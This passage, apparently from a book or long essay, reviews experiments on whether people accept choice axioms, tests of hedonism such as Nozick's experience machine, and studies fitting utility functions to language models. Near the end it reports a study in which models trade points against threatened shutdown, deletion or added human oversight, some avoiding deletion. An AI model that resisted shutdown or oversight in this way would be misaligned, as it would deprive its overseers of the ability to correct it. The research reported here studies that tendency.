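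| Axiom | Wanted it | Wanted its opposite | Broke it at least once, having wanted it | Conflicts where they changed choices to fit | Conflicts where they dropped the axiom | Conflicts they left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 12 | 38 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Stochastic dominance | 90 | 9 | 85 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 11 | 43 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | 83 | 14 | 75 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
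| Branch independence | 82 | 15 | 24 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | 85 | 5 | 46 | 79 | 0 | 13 |

In the remaining conflicts, people changed their choices but either still broke the axiom or dropped it. The rates at which people broke different axioms aren't comparable, because some axioms had more questions than others.

The online appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports that 60.0 per cent of participants wanted all six axioms. Wanting an axiom didn't help people follow it. They broke the axioms they had wanted 30 per cent of the time and the others 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 468 conflicts between an axiom people wanted and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict alone in 37 per cent. When they had broken a control axiom, they changed their choices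 to fit it in only 20 per cent of cases and dropped it in 35 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but caution that their work is an early step.

One of their questions resembles Allais's, with smaller prizes. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and later between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. The second pair cuts each chance of winning in the first to a quarter, so under independence someone who takes the certain $10 should also take the 25 per cent chance of $10. Of the 37 people who had wanted to follow independence but broke it here, 11, fewer than a third, changed their choices to fit the axiom. Four dropped the axiom, 21 left the conflict unresolved, and one changed a choice but still broke the axiom.

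It is tempting to say that the other 21 stood by their choices, but a question about dominance suggests otherwise. Participants chose between these two lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $2 | Chance of $3 | Chance of $16 | Chance of $19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | none | 5% | 85% |
| Second | 5% | 5% | none | 90% |

The second lottery gives at least as good a chance of reaching any sum. The first looks attractive only if you compare $16 with $3 and overlook the rest. Yet of 55 people who had wanted to follow the dominance axiom but broke it here, 25 left the conflict unresolved. It is hard to think of anything they could have cared about that would make the first lottery better. More likely, they didn't follow the explanation or were tired. There is some evidence of tiredness from another version of the experiment, in which it cost $1 to choose for oneself. People in that version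 left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up and 65 per cent the last time.

### Some axioms more than others

The overall figure of 47 per cent combines very different axioms, and dominance alone accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, so that people who broke an axiom several times didn't count for more than others. It confirmed that people preferred every axiom to its opposite. But it found only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite.

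This comparison is not very informative for some axioms. Hardly anyone had wanted the opposite of consistency, for example, and only seven choices conflicted with that opposite rule. The result for independence is more informative, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment on it with 500 people. Three quarters of them wanted independence and one quarter wanted its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit in 31 per cent of cases, and they did so at the same rate for the opposite rule, which reversed their own preferences. These corrections therefore can't count as evidence that people respect independence in particular.

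The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom more often than they dropped the axiom (36 per cent against 17). Those with above-average scores did both about equally often (27 and 30 per cent). People who dropped the axiom also thought for longer before their first click, 41 seconds compared with 28. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret, since a slow answer can be a sign of confusion. Still, the more reflective participants were no more willing to follow the axiom, contrary to what Savage might have hoped.

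Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who had wanted the axiom but broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again but was much smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. More worryingly, 51 per cent of participants wanted the opposite rule, compared with 78 per cent who wanted the axiom. There is little reason to switch from A to B because C is no longer available, so many of those who wanted the opposite rule probably hadn't understood it.

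Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but miss violations of complicated ones. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives involve only choices between lotteries, whereas independence, branch independence and dominance require people to think about mixtures or compare whole sets of chances. But Bayle and colleagues also say that people who violate independence are best understood as rejecting it. The two explanations don't fit together well, because someone who can't see that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it.

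### When people can see a reason to break the rule

Critics of Nielsen and Rehbeck, including Humphrey and Kruse, argue that the study's design favoured the axioms, because sensible rules look better next to the absurd ones used as controls, and because only people who had already accepted an axiom could reconsider it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tested this criticism with 237 students in Bonn, in an experiment first reported in 2024. They left out the control axioms, called the rules "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit every choice. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but not independence itself.

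They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms, namely to avoid regret. In this example, a random number decides which column applies:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second a 38 per cent chance, so the first dominates. But if the last column comes up, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. If she takes the second, she misses out on €21 at most. If she hates near misses enough, she may take the second on purpose.

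Without the absurd rules for comparison, fewer people wanted the axioms. The share who wanted them was still 83 per cent for dominance, but 68 per cent for transitivity, 54 per cent for consistency and only 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected it and ended up wanting the axiom, and intentional if the person kept it and ended up not wanting the axiom. About a quarter of the 948 cases (four axioms for each of 237 people) met one of these definitions, and 70 per cent of those were intentional. The intentional share was 45 per cent for dominance, 73 for transitivity, 75 for consistency and 91 for branch independence.

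This way of counting is also biased, because a participant who declined an axiom at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as having broken it intentionally, even if she was only clicking through the screens. Declining an axiom doesn't mean rejecting it either, since many people simply like to make their own choices. If we count only those who wanted the axiom at the start, the intentional share falls by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13 per cent for dominance, 43 for transitivity, 45 for consistency and 63 for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues reply that choice fatigue can't explain everything, because in 29 per cent of the intentional cases people had changed their minds about the axiom, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes.

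The method of counting doesn't explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Another 112 students in Bonn saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, and the 2024 version of the paper analyses their answers in nearly the same way as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. These students changed their choices to fit the axiom in 11 per cent of 95 conflicts, dropped the axiom in 36 per cent and left the conflict alone in 52 per cent. When the axiom was transitivity, they changed their choices to fit it in none of 42 conflicts, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed theirs in two thirds of cases.

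The kind of violation may explain this last difference. Most transitivity violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment came from a list of choices between one risky lottery and various certain sums. A person broke the axiom if, say, she took $14 over the lottery but the lottery over $15. Since she obviously prefers $15 to $14, this can only be a slip, and she will be glad to correct it. The Bonn students faced sets of three lotteries in which each choice in a circle could have its own reason, as each of Maurice's holiday preferences did. People seem to correct circles they fell into by accident but keep those they have reasons for. If so, asking whether people accept transitivity is misleading unless we specify the kind of case.

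### How much is deference?

The control axioms largely answer the worry that people accept axioms only to please the experimenter. Participants in the laboratory wanted the real axioms about eight times as often as the opposites. Some wanted both an axiom and its opposite, and 89 per cent of those who later dropped just one dropped the opposite. But these comparisons show only that people prefer the axioms to absurd rules, which is a low standard. There was also some deference to the control axioms. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a control axiom by changing one or the other, they changed their choices 36 per cent of the time.

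People can also follow a rule without believing that they made a mistake. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants reported switching every choice that conflicted with the rules to what the rule would pick, and wrote that those choices were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose". That sounds like someone with a preferential gap who was glad of a way to settle it. The same may be true of many people who corrected violations of consistency, because the researchers deliberately used pairs of lotteries that people find almost equally attractive.

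With these reservations, the evidence that people accept dominance is strong. It was the most popular axiom in both laboratories, and when the Bonn students saw their lotteries in the plainer format, with the prizes in increasing order, none of the 112 broke it. The evidence for the irrelevant-alternatives axiom is fairly strong, since people corrected their violations in the laboratory and, less often, online. People find transitivity persuasive when it catches a slip, but less so when they have a reason for each choice. The two laboratories got conflicting results on consistency.

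The evidence is weakest for independence and branch independence, which expected utility theory needs to rule out the Allais choices. The best evidence in favour of independence comes from an experiment that didn't name any rules. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people about investing for retirement, describing the same chances in different ways at different times, and then showed them their conflicting answers together. Nielsen and Rehbeck's smaller prizes illustrate the method. Suppose you have a one in four chance of reaching a second stage, where you will get either $10 or an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, whichever you choose now. Overall, this is a choice between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. Someone who chooses the $10 when the choice is described in stages, but the $13.50 when it is described by its overall chances, has given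 conflicting answers to the same question.

When people saw both descriptions at once, they revised their answers, on average, towards what independence requires. They had no rule to defer to, and their reason to revise came from their own answers. But someone who makes the Allais choices can agree that two descriptions of the same chances deserve the same answer and still deny that she has made a mistake. A certain million and an 11 per cent chance of a million are different prospects, and she may care about the certainty.

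## Do people care only about their own experience?

Someone who takes the certain million may want it partly to avoid the regret of having gambled and lost. Psychological hedonists go further and think that whatever a person pursues, she ultimately wants only her own pleasure and freedom from pain. A broader version adds other states of mind, such as believing that one is loved, but still nothing outside the mind. If either version is true, the parent's concern for her child is really about how she herself will feel, and she should take the pill that makes her calm and certain of the child's safety.

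We can't test this by watching her protect the child, because she would also feel terrible if the child were hurt. We need cases in which the more pleasant option differs from the one that gives people what they say they care about. Hedonists predict that people will choose whatever they expect to feel best, and won't mind which of two lives they get if both feel the same. People who knowingly accept a less pleasant life for the sake of something else are evidence against hedonism. A hedonist could insist that they must have expected some hidden pleasure, but then hedonism, like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, would fit any behavior.

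### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick described the best-known case of this kind in 1974. A machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In a later version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you did. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The delusion box is a similar device for artificial agents.

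Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took this to refute hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't strictly follow, since most people could be mistaken about what is good for them, as they could be in valuing wealth. But psychological hedonism is a theory about what people want, so refusals count against it more directly.

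In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports trying Nozick's 1974 version on 79 first-year students, of whom 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. However, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, for example that the machine might break down. Another 9 per cent said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as users do in that version, which is a reason a hedonist could give. A further 10 per cent called the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers put down to overactive imagination. The encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

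Some students said they had responsibilities to other people, which is the kind of answer we should expect from people who care about more than their own experience. Researchers who want to know what is good for a person treat this answer as a mistake, because the story tells readers to set other people aside.

### People who are already inside

People often prefer to keep things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test whether this explains the refusals, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had lived in a machine all along, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. He told each group of 24 something different about their life outside. Among those told they were in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine, compared with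 50 per cent of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Among those told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that they may dislike risk, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

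His results suggest that the 84 per cent figure overstates how much people value reality. But someone who values reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, and a hedonist can say that the students who unplugged for Monaco did it for the money. Unplugging would also mean losing everyone they knew in the machine. A mother, for example, would lose the child she thought she had raised. The philosopher Basil Smith made a similar criticism and ran his own version, which stressed that people would have to start life again outside. In his more varied sample, 71 per cent stayed. They may have been attached to particular people and projects, as most of us are, and not just to familiar routines or pleasant feelings.

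### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger called Boris, who discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine and nearly all his worst from reality. Boris must choose one for good, and will forget having chosen. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends and assuming the machine always worked.

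About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's version. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributed the difference to three changes. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12. He concluded that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only states of mind are good for us.

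Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would have a much more enjoyable life in the machine. People who choose it for him may care about reality but care more about a large gain in pleasure. Suppose someone counts each unit of pleasure as 1 and living in reality as 3. A machine life with 10 units of pleasure scores 10 and a real life with 5 units scores 8, so this person chooses the machine. If both lives had 5 units of pleasure, the real life would score 8 and the machine life 5, so the same person would choose reality. A hedonist would also choose the machine in the first case, so we can tell the two people apart only by making the lives equally pleasant.

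Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

According to the encyclopedia, the study is badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who thought the lives equally good should have split about evenly between the options, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who thought it very unlikely that reality mattered would still choose it. The result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight,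 but not that they give it much.

### Friends and pills

For his talk, Weijers also asked 140 Americans whether they themselves should accept a permanent place in an experience machine, and 42 per cent said yes. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. They would never have contact with these people again, but the machine would provide enhanced versions of them. In this second group, 68 per cent would accept.

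A hedonist would also expect this shift, because real life is lonelier without friends or family. The shift therefore doesn't show that many people in the first group stayed out because they wanted their actual friends rather than the machine's good imitations. A better test would keep both lives equally enjoyable and vary only whether the friends were real.

When Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. This may be because the pill changes how a person feels but leaves her able to see the world and the people in it, though pills are also more familiar than tanks and electrodes. If the first explanation is right, many people don't mind artificial pleasure itself, but do mind losing touch with everything else.

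### Happiness and the job with more pay

Few people will ever be offered such a machine. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 Americans about more ordinary choices. In one example, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only six. Most participants said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier. The results, in percentages, were these:

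| Group | Would choose what they thought would make them happier | Happier with sleep, would choose pay | Happier with pay, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| National telephone sample | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Cornell University students | 75 | 23 | 1 |

The Cornell figures leave out the 8 per cent who expected to be equally happy either way.

Across 13 scenarios, people chose what they thought would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. If the other answers were careless, they should have gone in both directions about equally often, as they did when students chose between an apple and an orange. But whenever one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to say it would make them happier. Asking some people only about choice and others only about happiness still left an average gap of 7.4 percentage points,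 down from 10.8.

The gap was largest for the choice between following a passion and taking a more practical career, which is much like the choice between poetry and law. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 per cent said they would be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, and only 3 per cent said the reverse.

The students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life. The researchers then estimated how far a student's choice, measured on a six-point scale, moved towards an option for each extra point she gave it on one aspect when her other ratings stayed the same.

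| Aspect | All ten student scenarios | Passion or practical career |
|---|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Control over one's life | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Family's happiness | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Social status | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Happiness predicted choices much better than any other aspect. By itself it accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. In the career scenario, however, adding them raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent. The assumption that people want only to be happy is therefore a reasonable approximation for choices between fruits but a poor one for choices between careers.

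These figures count against the claim that people want only happiness, but not all of them count against the broader claim that people want only experiences. A sense of purpose, for example, is itself a state of mind. But the family's happiness isn't one of the student's own experiences, and it had nearly as much weight as her own happiness when she was choosing a career. In a smaller pilot, people chose between a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms and one in which they haven't. More people chose the first while expecting to be happier in the second than the other way round.

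### Real choices and longer lists

All these choices were hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more for things than they really do. The same four economists therefore studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and a national system uses the rankings to assign places. The economists surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings, and asked how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be in each programme. The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the programmes, such as prestige, than their expected happiness did. Expected life satisfaction came closer to matching the rankings.

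A list of twelve aspects may still leave out much of what people want. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled more than a hundred from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. About 4,600 Americans chose between combinations of changes in these aspects, such as a little more of one and a little less of another. Happiness and life satisfaction ranked high, as did aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. Some of these matter to people partly because they make life more pleasant, but happiness was a separate item on the list.

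### Could a hedonist explain the results?

Benjamin and colleagues compared people's choices with their own predictions of what would make them happy, so poor prediction would not explain a mismatch between the two. If a student wrongly thinks a higher salary will make her happy, she will make the same mistake in both answers, and they will agree.

Another reply is that people say what they think they ought to say. An earlier version of the paper, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), answers that social or moral pressure would probably push people towards the lower-paid job, whereas respondents leaned towards the higher-paid one. This is fairly convincing for the patients in Denver, but less so for students at a selective university, who may feel they ought to be ambitious.

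Other psychologists have suggested that choosing more money over more happiness is a mistake, because people give too much weight to things they can easily count. But only 7 per cent of the students said that any such choices they had made were mistakes, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Weakness of will doesn't explain the results either. Many participants also said what they would want themselves to choose, and this differed from what they expected to choose in 28 per cent of cases, but leaving those cases out didn't change the main findings.

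Hedonists could also give up the claim about what people expect and make one about where desires come from. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. He may be partly right, since the thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant, and people avoid unpleasant things, such as going to the dentist, even when they would benefit later. But a desire can come from pleasure and still be about something else. A parent may have grown attached to her baby because holding the baby felt good, but she now wants the child to be safe, and she could go on wanting that even if she knew she would never hear of the child again.

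### How much people differ

In a seminar paper, *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, the economist Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino describes an experiment in which people made choices on behalf of someone whose beliefs differed from the truth. Forty-two per cent of participants treated that person's welfare as independent of what the person believed, 29 per cent gave weight to both the facts and the person's beliefs, and 22 per cent considered only the beliefs, as a hedonist would. So about seven in ten thought the facts mattered even if the person never learned them. But because some people judge as hedonists would, we shouldn't assume that everyone would refuse the pill, even if most parents would.

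It is hard to say who these people are. Benjamin and colleagues found few differences by sex, age, education or income in how often choice and predicted happiness disagreed. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who were depressed or interested in virtual reality were more willing to enter the machine, but he tested many possible explanations without correcting for how many he tested, so some of these links may be due to chance. Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story, and about as likely to ignore its terms.

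We know even less about differences between cultures. The surveys of happiness and choice were all American, and most of the experience-machine studies used students or people recruited online. Basil Smith's sample came from two countries, and its 71 per cent was not far from the 59 per cent De Brigard found among students in one country. That is some reason to think the students weren't unusual, but we can infer little from it about societies with very different ideas of family, duty or religion. The weights especially could be quite different there, since even the three American groups differed in how often they would give up happiness for pay.

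## Does a fitted utility function show what a language model cares about?

Researchers can test language models more cleanly than people, who get tired during a long survey or start matching their answers to their earlier ones. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so the model can't make its answers consistent by remembering them. The researcher can then fit a utility function to some of the choices and check whether it predicts the others, or anything the model does outside the questionnaire. Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, so a good fit means little unless the function also predicts something new.

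### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this on 23 language models, including GPT-4o. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented these to each model in pairs, as options A and B, and asked it to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome, so a model that always replied "A" would count as choosing each outcome half the time.

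Their utility function allows for answers that vary. An outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a fall in world poverty has a mean utility of 1 and a parrot has a mean utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The number in square brackets is then 1, and the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time. Such a function can easily fail to fit, because 500 means and 500 variances have to account for choices among nearly 125,000 possible pairs.

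The function fitted larger models better, and it more accurately predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if a model answered at random. Larger models also ranked lotteries more closely in line with their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. A simple formula could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

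Utility Engineering calculates from fitted curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The curve for each country gives the utility of saving N people as a ln N + b, where a measures how much the model responds to numbers. The exchange rate depends heavily on a. If a is the same for both countries, one life in the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. A difference of 2.3 between b₁ and b₂ gives a rate of ten to one if a is 1, but about three to one if a is 2. So a model that responds little to numbers can have a high exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country.

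### Changing the question

Language models' answers, like people's, depend on how we ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They varied whether the list of answers began with the strongest or the weakest, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. They also asked models to compare cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before their rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values.

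Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, which removes a bias towards whichever comes first. Averaging can't remove a bias that the format introduces into every question, such as one caused by requiring a single-letter answer with no reasons.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For example, if the original outcome were a river becoming clean enough to fish in, the river might be only slightly less polluted in a worse version and clean enough to drink from in a better one. They call the seven versions a ladder, and kept 100 ladders after checking that another model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the order. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model that chooses the fishable river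 over a parrot half the time should choose the drinkable river over the parrot at least as often.

Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these sequences of seven never fell from one version to the next. But when the models had to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they almost always agreed with the researchers about which versions were better.

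Ajayi and colleagues tested several models with and without a setting that makes the model reason before it answers:

| Model | Sequences that never fell, without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

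Reasoning helped most of these models, but size didn't reliably help. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version, and even with reasoning it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model that scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence rises with scale.

The test is strict, though, because a sequence fails if any of its six steps goes down. If each step had an independent 92 per cent chance of not going down, about 60 per cent of sequences would pass, so the average score is compatible with models getting most steps right. The test also passes a model that ignores the differences between versions, because a flat sequence has no downward steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed unusually little from the worst version to the best, so some of its success may come from not responding to the differences.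 A version's position on its ladder did help to predict held-out choices. So the models do seem to respond to how good an outcome is, but not reliably enough to put all seven versions in order.

A model's choices can also depend on details that don't affect the goods. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between products of different quality, and every model was more likely to pick the premium one when the question included a cue associated with pleasure rather than practicality. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of from a current account raised the rate at which models chose the premium product by 36 per cent. No single utility for the premium product can explain these effects, which are similar to those seen in people.

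### Points against deletion

If a model cares about two things, it should be willing to give up some amount of one for the other. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for such trade-offs with a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its goal is to get as many points as possible. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty the model might want to avoid, at an intensity from 0 to 10. The penalty is either less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time.

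The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each version 50 times at every intensity. They sorted the 48 combinations of model and version as follows:

| How choices changed with intensity | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large, smooth change | 1 | 2.1% |
| Clear change, usually a sharp switch | 4 | 8.3% |
| Significant but weak or irregular change | 17 | 35.4% |
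| No detectable trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

They count only the top two rows, which hold five cases (10.4 per cent), as meaningfully coherent. Three of the five involved deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the deletion threat reached intensity 5, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 gave them up as soon as there was any threat.

The bottom row isn't evidence of incoherence. In four of the six versions, Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same answer at every intensity. An agent would do that if it cared only about points, or if it simply followed the instruction to maximise them. The third row includes some strong responses. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities increased, but the researchers classed the response as weak because the change was irregular. The study does show that few of these models gave up points in an orderly way to avoid things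 that would supposedly be bad for them.

A model might also avoid shutdown only to keep collecting points. To test this explanation, Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game with a note that this was the final round, which should have removed that motive. The results didn't fit it, but this version had only ten trials at each intensity.

### Letting the model decline to choose

The forced choices so far can't distinguish between a preference, indifference and a preferential gap, because the model has to pick something. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of lives in different countries, giving GPT-4o a scale with or without a neutral answer in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others when there was no neutral answer, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but answered "no preference" for every pair when there was one.

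The forced choice may have produced the ranking of countries. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned to answer that all lives are equal but have a bias that appears when that answer isn't available. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny the bias if asked directly. Under the small-improvement test, if GPT-4o still had no preference between saving ten lives in one country and eleven in another, its neutral answers would look more like a gap in its preferences, or a trained refusal to compare lives, than like indifference.

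In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied neutral answers in 24 models, including several versions of Llama, Claude and Mistral. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each model. One ranking came from asking the model which of two values mattered more, and the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. They then varied whether the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

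| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing Llama 3.1 405B to give neutral answers to questions about values raised the correlation between its ranking of values and its choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the model could decline to rank two values but ranked them anyway, its ranking predicted its choices fairly well. This is some of the better evidence that models have preferences that carry over from one kind of question to another. Models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the questions about values, so a questionnaire that forces them to choose probably mixes these firmer preferences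 with many arbitrary answers.

The sharp drop in the bottom row is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, and some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma. If a model takes a side in only 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas, a low correlation may reflect how little data there is for ranking 16 values. But the neutral answers are informative too, since "depends" is often a sensible reply to a dilemma, and a person with firm values might give it as well.

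### Offering a reward

People usually work for what they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utility functions to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The functions covered policies and saving the lives of various animals and of people of various nationalities and religions. On average, the functions predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices.

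The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. The instructions said that if the work was selected as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version this came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the reward. The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the instructions:

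| What the instructions included | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the work |
|---|---|---|
| A reward the model ranked high | A reward it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The other rows rule out some easy explanations. The models could do better work when told to, and the judges could recognise it. The stated consequence could also affect their work, since models did worse when success would fund something harmful.

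Even so, the result doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless. The models rank saving people of one nationality below saving people of another, but both outcomes are good, and someone who cared about both might work equally hard for either. The contrast between good causes and the harmful ones in the bottom row is much sharper, because companies had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful ones. Models may also treat the sponsor as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

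The finding shows that a utility function can predict more than 90% of a model's choices between outcomes and still be no help in predicting how hard the model will work to bring those outcomes about.

### Doing the chosen task

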